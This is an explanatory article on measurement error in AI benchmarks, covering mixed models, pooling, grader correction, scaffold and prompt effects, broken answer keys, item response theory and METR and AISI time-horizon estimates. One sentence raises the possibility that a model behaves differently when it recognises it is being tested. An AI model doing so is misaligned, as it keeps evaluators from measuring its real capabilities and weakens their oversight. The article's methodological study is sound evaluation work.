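Here a(m) is the AI model's general ability, c(m,b) is how much stronger or weaker it is on the benchmark than its general ability suggests, and d(i) is the difficulty of the question. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates each general ability separately but treats the c and d values as draws from two bell curves centred on zero. It estimates the width of each curve from the data. A narrow curve for c means each AI model is about equally strong on every benchmark, so its benchmark estimates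 shrink strongly towards its general ability. Some versions also let questions differ in discrimination, which is how sharply they separate stronger AI models from weaker ones.

To get generalized accuracy from an ability on the log-odds scale, a tester has to average over the distribution of question difficulties. If a(m) is 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty from a benchmark where it has no particular strength. But if difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its accuracy over the whole population of questions is only about 65%, because hard questions lower its accuracy more than easy ones raise it.

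*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a larger statistical model of this type to nine agent benchmarks, 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. Its 29,923 results cover less than 4% of the possible combinations of task, AI model and scaffold, so most estimates depend heavily on pooling.

### The NIST and UK methods

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on results from 22 AI models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They compared three ways to estimate generalized accuracy: a simple average with the standard error from the previous section, a method that made better use of repeated runs of each question, and a mixed model. On GPQA Diamond, all three gave similar scores, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much too wide because they included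 sampling error.

In simulations, Keller and colleagues also found that mixed models estimated generalized accuracy correctly. But the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and the evidence comes mostly from larger benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. According to Arawjo, the NIST report itself warns that any non-Bayesian method is of limited use on very small benchmarks.

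*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed for smaller tests, and recommends Bayesian mixed models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In a Bayesian model, the tester specifies a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each quantity, before seeing the data. The result is a probability distribution, which is useful when a safety policy sets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25% and a model gets 8 of 40 questions right. Its score of 20% is below the threshold, but the simple Beta–Bernoulli method gives a 27% probability that its true accuracy is above 25%.

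The paper's worked examples are less convincing about small samples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 83–85% on reasoning. Conventional 95% intervals for the same data are almost identical, as one would expect with so many questions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that the conventional error bars were misleadingly narrow, but they compared bars showing one standard error with 95% intervals from HiBayES.

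Their third example, which is closer to the intended use, covers 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about ten runs per task for each set-up. On most tasks, the AI models either always passed or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, fitted these results better than a standard binomial model. The binomial model would count ten passes on one task as ten separate pieces of evidence about an AI model's general ability, so it would tend to overstate the precision of its estimates.

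The paper counts two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies inside the wider one, which is risky for small benchmarks. An interval from 20% to 80% would contain almost any narrower interval, so a badly measured model would look equivalent to nearly every other model. It is safer to decide in advance the largest gap between two models that would be unimportant, and then check that the whole interval for the gap is within that limit.

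### What can go wrong with pooling

Partial pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets one benchmark apart from the rest. Suppose a model averages 20% across a family of hazardous-task benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between benchmarks, and then passes 9 out of 10 virology tasks. The pooled estimate for virology is 48%. If the model really is as good at virology as its raw score suggests, pooling removes most of the difference between virology and the other benchmarks.

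A posterior predictive check can catch this. The tester simulates new results from the fitted model and checks whether the real results would be unusual among them. In the virology example, a benchmark from this family would produce nine or more passes out of ten only about once in 2,700 simulations. That is good evidence that virology doesn't belong in the pool, so the tester should report it separately or collect more data.

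Priors can also influence an estimate too much. In the first HiBayES example, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the range. That example had thousands of answers, enough to outweigh the prior. If the spread were 0.1, a benchmark's ten answers, with a pass rate of around 60%, would get only about 2% of the weight in its estimate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating scores from the prior before looking at the data. With this prior, nearly all the simulated benchmark scores would fall within a few points of each other, which is unrealistic for most AI models. Refitting with a wider prior shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

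Question difficulty may not follow the assumed pattern either. Difficulties may form two clumps instead of a bell curve, as the GAIA results suggest, or a question may be hard for one AI model and easy for another. Human difficulty ratings don't reliably fix this, since Keller and colleagues found that question writers' ratings on GPQA Diamond were only weakly related to difficulty for AI models. Testers can fit several versions of the statistical model and compare how well each would predict new data, as Luettgau and colleagues did for GAIA.

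As a diagnostic, UK AISI's *HiBayES* software runs the estimation four times from separate starting points and checks that the runs agree. Agreement means that the computer has solved the equations properly, but a badly chosen model can pass this test. The software's page advises testers to explore their data and the candidate models before using HiBayES.

### Choosing a method

Two cases need methods that the comparisons above left out. For partial-credit scores, Arawjo recommends calculating a t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back. These intervals had 95% coverage on average and 90% in the worst case. For a short, fixed list of questions with many runs each, such as a mathematics contest, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) estimates the probability of each outcome on every question and adds runs until the interval is narrow enough.

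| Data | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One model, tens of independent right-or-wrong questions | Wilson, or Clopper–Pearson if missing the true value would be costly |
| One model, partial credit | t-interval on the log-odds scale |
| Questions in groups | Wilson with an effective number of questions, or a Bayesian model with a success rate for each group |
| Two models, same right-or-wrong questions | Bonett–Price interval for the gap |
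| Two models, different questions or only total scores | Bayesian interval for the gap |
| Fixed questions, many runs of each | Bayesian estimate for each question, then averaged |
| Many models or benchmarks, few questions in each | Mixed model with partial pooling, with unpooled intervals alongside |
| Several hundred independent questions, score not close to 0 or 100% | Normal interval |

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 questions. A tester can instead publish the result for each question in a test that small.

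## Which errors remain however many questions are added?

Adding questions reduces an error only if the error varies independently from one question to the next. If something shifts the scores on all the questions together, a bigger benchmark just measures the shifted score more precisely. With V as the variance of a single question's score, as before, and C as the variance of the shared shift:

standard error = √(V/n + C)

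As n grows, V/n becomes negligible and the standard error levels off at √C. C cannot be estimated from results that use a single prompt, scaffold and grader, so the usual formula omits it.

Most sources of measurement error contribute to both terms:

| Source of error | Do more questions reduce it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying answers and agent runs | Yes | More runs of each question |
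| Prompt wording | Only the part that differs between questions | Several wordings |
| Scaffold | Only the part that differs between questions | Several scaffolds |
| Computing environment | Random crashes, yes; tight resource limits, no | Matched limits, runs on different days |
| Graders | Random slips, yes; consistent leniency or strictness, no | Several graders, a sample checked by people |
| Wrong answer keys | No, if the new questions have as many errors | Corrected keys |

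If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, many of its scores also shift together, and adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal the shift.

### Varying answers and agent runs

Run-to-run variation averages out as questions are added, but it is still large in agent tests of ordinary size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Many claimed improvements are three points or less, but at a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by three points or more about one time in six.

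A temperature of zero did not make the runs identical. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, and an agent's early choices affect everything it does later. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. In one scaffold, the lower temperature also cut the score of DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

A model's score on a single task can vary far more between runs than its score on a whole benchmark. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, reports a task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, even though each run began from an identical copy of the software.

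*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that when two models are compared, variation in each model's answers to the same question usually causes more error than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from varying answers. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-Bench Verified. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error of the difference in scores by about three quarters. All of this evidence comes from tests of correctness, so tests of refusals or deception may behave differently.

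### Prompt wording

A new wording may raise or lower a model's score across the whole benchmark, and adding questions doesn't reduce this error. It may also help on some questions and hurt on others, but those effects average out over a large benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports average accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3% for four wordings tried on MMLU questions. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the result, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

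That test drew on a pool of only 200 questions, and wording matters more on larger benchmarks. Suppose different wordings shift the MMLU score with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is roughly what a 1.4-point range among four wordings suggests. For a model with an accuracy of about 85%, the errors would be:

| Questions | Standard error from questions alone | Standard error including wording | Actual coverage of the usual 95% interval |
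|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 91% |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 57% |

Here the target is the model's accuracy averaged over reasonable wordings. As the benchmark grows, the interval narrows but stays centred on the score for one wording, so it covers the target less often. Messing's simulations show the same pattern. The 0.7-point figure may be too high, since some of the range between the four wordings is noise.

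Other tests have found larger effects. Messing cites a 2024 study in which changes in formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models as agents, with five runs per task. The agents often handled real technical faults, such as timeouts, well, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

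### Scaffold and computing environment

Bjarnason and colleagues' results also show how much a scaffold can matter. They tested DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral, in a minimal scaffold of their own (nano-agent) and in R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. The scores below are averages over ten runs at the temperatures that the developers recommend:

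| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

Devstral-2 leads by 32 points in one scaffold and by half a point in the other. Using ten times as many tasks would make the estimate of each lead more precise, but it wouldn't show which lead better reflects the underlying models.

Score gaps between scaffolds are usually smaller for leading models, but still bigger than many differences on leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested models on SWE-Bench Verified in several scaffolds. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

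The computers that run an agent's code can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and tried six settings for computing resources, from a strict limit to no limit.

Tripling the strict limit cut the share of tasks that crashed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed were already heading for a wrong solution. Removing the limit cut crashes by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Agents could now install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory, so the benchmark itself had become easier. Between the strict limit and no limit, the success rate rose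 by 6 points.

In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the set-ups match. It tested mainly its own models, so the size of the effect on other models is uncertain. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

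Some environmental noise averages out when testing is spread over several days, but not when questions are added. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, although it didn't measure the effect. A tester who runs the whole benchmark in one afternoon can't average out this variation.

### Dividing the variance between models, questions and scaffolds

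With several sources of error, a tester needs to know which one to spend money on. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, answers this by splitting the variation in scores into parts. Three of them matter most for ranking models:

- M, the variance between models, which comes from real differences in their average performance over all questions and scaffolds.
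- Q, the model-by-question variance, which arises because each model does unusually well on some questions and unusually badly on others.
- S, the model-by-scaffold variance, which arises because some scaffolds suit some models better, as nano-agent suited Devstral-2.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. With n questions and s scaffolds, it is:

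reliability = M / (M + Q/n + S/s)

The formula has no terms for question difficulty or scaffold benefits that are the same for every model. These effects cancel out, as in a paired comparison, as long as every model takes the same questions in the same scaffolds.

Suppose M is 100, Q is 1,000 and S is 50, in squared percentage points. These correspond to standard deviations of 10, 32 and 7 points.

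| Questions | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 100 / (100 + 25 + 50) | 0.57 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 100 / (100 + 2.5 + 50) | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1 | No limit | 100 / (100 + 0 + 50) | 0.67 |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 100 / (100 + 25 + 12.5) | 0.73 |

Increasing the number of questions from 40 to 400 raises reliability from 0.57 to 0.66, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.67. Using four scaffolds with the original 40 questions gives higher reliability than 400 questions do, with less than half as many runs. The full formula has one more term, for noise specific to one combination of model, question and scaffold. Adding either questions or scaffolds reduces this term.

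Reliability also depends on which models are tested. If they are closely matched, M might be 25 instead of 100, and the reliability with 40 questions and one scaffold would be only 0.25.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies this theory to real leaderboards, using 30,859 agent runs on the nine benchmarks from Princeton HAL and 13 from the Harbor Index. On the nine HAL benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. For rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. The ranges differ, even though the data are the same, because a good match between model and scaffold is a real advantage for someone who plans to use that pair but noise for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

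The paper also estimates how well two scaffolds would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web.

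These estimates come from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so the 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The general result is more reliable than any single estimate because it follows from the formula. If models respond differently to scaffolds, adding tasks can't average those differences away.

Adding more questions in the same languages would also help little in estimating how a model performs in an untested one. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on questions about short texts in several languages. Each model's score varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points. Within a language, the standard error was only about 1 point, including error from both the choice of questions and variation in the model's answers.

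All these reliability figures concern rankings. A scaffold that raises every model's score by five points leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can change which models cross an index's fixed danger threshold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark it examined.

### Graders and how to correct for them

Many benchmarks use an AI model as a judge, and judges differ in strictness. Messing measured this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, by having three AI judges rate 141 answers from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating. Another 16.7% came from disagreements about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of the prompt. Adding more answers would reduce the variance from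 disagreements about particular answers, but not the variance from strictness and prompt wording, which together make up more than half the total.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Going further, to five wordings and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%. Averaging makes the rating more stable, but it doesn't correct a bias that the judges share. If all three are too lenient, their average will be too, and only a comparison with human judgements can reveal this.

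If a tester knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, the pass rate can be corrected. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and that it passes 20% of a model's answers. Those passes are a mixture of right answers and wrong answers that slipped through. With a for the share of right answers accepted and r for the share of wrong answers rejected:

observed pass rate = true rate × a + (1 − true rate) × (1 − r)

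Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (observed pass rate + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

In the example, this is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6%. As a check, 1,000 answers would include about 176 right ones, of which the grader accepts 159. It also accepts 41 of the 824 wrong ones, for a total of 200 accepted answers.

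*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With this grader, the raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above a third. A model that never succeeds still scores 5%, which is a serious error in a test of a rare and dangerous capability.

The correction makes the interval wider for two reasons. Dividing by 0.85 stretches the sampling error, and the grader's error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of answers that people have checked. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes both:

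standard error = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − p)² × r(1 − r)/m₀ + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁) / (a + r − 1)

Here p̂ is the observed pass rate, p is the corrected one, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people checked. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary answers, much as the Wilson interval does. Without that adjustment, 400 graded answers give these intervals:

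| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.0% | 16.1–23.9% |
| Correction with exact error rates | 17.6% | 13.0–22.3% |
| Correction with error rates from 100 wrong and 100 right answers | 17.6% | 11.3–24.0% |

Even with an unlimited number of graded answers, the last method would have a standard error of 2.2 points, which only more human checking could reduce. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about how often the grader accepts wrong answers, so checking about 150 wrong answers and 50 right ones would reduce it more than checking 100 of each.

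The correction becomes unstable with a weak grader because it divides by a + r − 1, which is then close to zero. This divisor is 0.85 in the example and would be zero for a grader that ignored the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the divisor for two AI judges on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On mathematics, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. On biology, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

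Such differences make it risky to measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Suppose two models are both right 17.6% of the time, but the second writes more persuasively, so the grader accepts 10% of its wrong answers instead of 5%. Correcting the second model's observed pass rate of 24.1% with the error rates measured on the first gives 22.5%, which falsely puts it about five points ahead. In Fiedler's biology test, using shared error rates made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value.

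An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts with the pass rate that people found in a checked sample, then adjusts it for the difference between the grader's pass rates on all the answers and on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method performed better with weak graders. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because the alternative can be biased when the checked answers come from a different mix of questions. A tester can avoid this problem, and avoid applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another's, by having people check a random sample of each model's own answers to the benchmark. This costs more, but it is the better choice when the gap between models matters.

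### Wrong answer keys

The grader correction treats human judgements as the truth, so it can't help if the people checking the answers rely on a faulty key. Repeated runs don't help either, since every run uses the same key. New questions from the same source will probably contain errors at the same rate.

Recent audits have found high error rates in prominent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update to a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Of the 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, a total of 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

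Errors in the answer key can lower scores without changing how models rank. If a tenth of the keyed answers are wrong and no model gives the wrong answer listed in the key, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score 81% and 72%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the order is right. An index that only ranks models would be little affected, while one with a fixed threshold could place a model on the wrong side of it.

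In programming benchmarks, the tests that check the code serve as the answer key, and they can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so both figures could be too low.

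Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so they rejected correct code. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The engineers named this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the sound tasks were worth only about 70 points, so at least about 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. The score therefore can't be corrected by assuming that the model failed every broken task.

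Expert review reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. To create SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that flaws remained, including tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit.

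## Why does a score say less when a model passes almost everything or almost nothing?

A benchmark measures capability less precisely when a model passes almost everything or almost nothing, even though the score's standard error is smaller there. On a benchmark of 40 questions, the standard error is 7.9 points at a score of 50% and 3.4 points at 95%. But a model that already solves nearly everything can become far more capable and gain only a point or two, so a narrow range of scores covers a wide range of capabilities. The same happens near zero, where a model can improve a lot before it solves anything.

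### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which CAISI uses for its capability index, separates a model's ability from its score. Its two-parameter logistic version is a close relative of the logistic mixed model. It gives the chance of a right answer as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises around that point as ability increases.

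On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model's chance of success is 50% at an ability of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, 95% at 3 and 98% at 4. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, but the first unit adds 23 percentage points to the expected score and the fourth adds only 3.

### The standard error of ability

Suppose all n questions have the same difficulty and discrimination, and the model's accuracy is p. The slope of the curve at that accuracy is a × p(1 − p), which is how fast accuracy rises with ability. Dividing the standard error of the score by this slope converts it into ability units:

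standard error of ability = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (a × p(1 − p)) = 1 / (a × √(n × p(1 − p)))

The term p(1 − p) is now in the denominator, so the error in ability grows as the error in the score shrinks. With 40 questions and a discrimination of 1, the results are:

| Accuracy | Standard error of score (points) | Standard error of ability | Questions needed for an ability error of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
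| 50% | 7.9 | 0.32 | 40 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 0.40 | 63 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 0.53 | 111 |
| 95% | 3.4 | 0.73 | 211 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 1.59 | 1,010 |

The errors are the same for accuracies of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%.

The error bars on a chart of raw scores don't show how precisely we know each model's ability. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 has a higher score and a narrower error bar than GLM-5.2, but we know its ability less well. If the questions were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, the error in estimated ability would be 0.34 for GPT-5.5 and 0.25 for GLM-5.2.

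Each answer also affects the estimated ability more near the top. Going from 20 correct answers out of 40 to 21 raises the estimate by 0.10, while going from 38 to 39 raises it by 0.72, so one lucky guess or faulty question has about seven times the effect. With 40 out of 40, the estimate is infinite. The Wilson interval for a perfect score starts at 91.2%, which puts the model at least 2.3 units above the difficulty of the questions, but the score sets no upper limit. A prior can make the estimate finite, but the upper limit then comes from the prior, not the model's answers.

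Real questions differ in difficulty, so each one contributes a different amount. A question's information is a² × P(1 − P), and the general formula is:

standard error of ability = 1 / √(total information from all questions)

The information function shows how a question's information changes with the ability of the model taking it. It peaks where ability equals difficulty and falls towards zero on both sides. Doubling a question's discrimination from 1 to 2 quadruples its information at the peak but narrows the range of abilities where it is useful. For a model two units above the difficulty, a question with discrimination 2 provides less information than one with discrimination 1 (0.07 against 0.10).

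### How METR estimates time horizons

Units of ability are hard to interpret, so METR, a research non-profit, expresses ability as human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

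METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs each AI model several times on every task, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

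Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's 50% horizon. This is the two-parameter logistic curve with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The main difference is that each AI model, rather than each task, has its own slope, β.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon (h) of about 12 hours and a slope (β) of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

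In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says it calculates intervals with a bootstrap. The roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. The bootstrap resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore includes both the error from having few tasks and the variation between runs, but it treats the human times as exact.

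### What happens at the end of the task set

The intervals around METR's horizon estimates are wide, and they widen as models approach the longest tasks. In a January note, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval is an extrapolation.

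In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

Short tasks can't make up for the lack of long ones. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that these results add almost no information. If all tasks have the same discrimination, the 82 together provide about as much information as six tasks that the model passes half the time.

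The short tasks can even distort the estimate. When METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few failures on long tasks to correct this.

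Other reasonable choices in the analysis also matter more at the end of the range. METR tried about a dozen ways to fit the success curve, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. A version with one slope for all AI models best predicted results on unseen task families, and it put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the original estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it removed high scores on a few AI research problems. Most alternatives lowered the estimate, but the results generally stayed within the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

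The human times also add error. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of a task's typical time, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14% but changed the estimated doubling time of horizons by less than 10%, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon.

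Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

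The direct remedy is to add longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a set with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from over four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of those 31 tasks had human timings. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning applies to the earlier set.

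### Six long cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem with hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons from a set whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Its longer estimates rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, which few people have completed under timed conditions. AISI warns that a larger sample could include long tasks that models find harder or easier, which would lower or raise the estimates.

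Claude Mythos Preview passed all six tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. If each task counts as one question, the Wilson interval for six passes out of six starts at 61%, so a perfect record on these tasks alone can't show that a model would pass 80% of similar ones. It also can't show how much longer a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

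AISI keeps the horizons measurable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit understates what models can do. In AISI's larger simulated attacks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. A low limit is therefore reasonable for comparing models and tracking progress under constant conditions, but poor for estimating the most a model could do.

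### Shorter tests

If questions far from a model's ability provide little information, a tester can leave them out. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), using eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and 192 models. They collected one answer from each model to each available question, dropped the questions on which every model got the same result, and fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark. "Ability" here means the tendency to give whatever response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering truthfully.

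Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so some questions were far more useful than others. To test shorter versions, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used three quarters of the models to choose questions, then predicted the full results of the remaining quarter. They repeated this with 20 random splits and compared the chosen questions with random sets of the same size.

Three fixed tests of 25 questions, one for each of the main traits that the benchmarks measured, gave these results:

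| Trait | Reduction in error compared with random questions | Rank correlation with full results, chosen questions | Rank correlation, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing requests | 24% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 15% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Handling of harm that depends on context | 3% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones, and their rank correlation with the full results was 0.92 to 0.94. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the cost saving at 97 to 99%.

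Most of that saving comes from asking only ten questions, which random selection could do too. If error falls with the square root of the number of questions, the adaptive method reduces error about as much as increasing the number of random questions from 10 to between 15 and 23. The advantage also shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 questions, random selection matched or beat the adaptive test at predicting the score on five of the eight benchmarks.

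A shorter test can at best reproduce the full benchmark's result, including its biases. It may also become outdated sooner, because questions that separate today's models could be too easy for the next ones.

### Too few models

Choosing informative questions requires good estimates of discrimination, which depend on how many models have taken the test. If every model above a certain ability passes a question and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The difficulty estimate is minus infinity if every model passes and plus infinity if every model fails.

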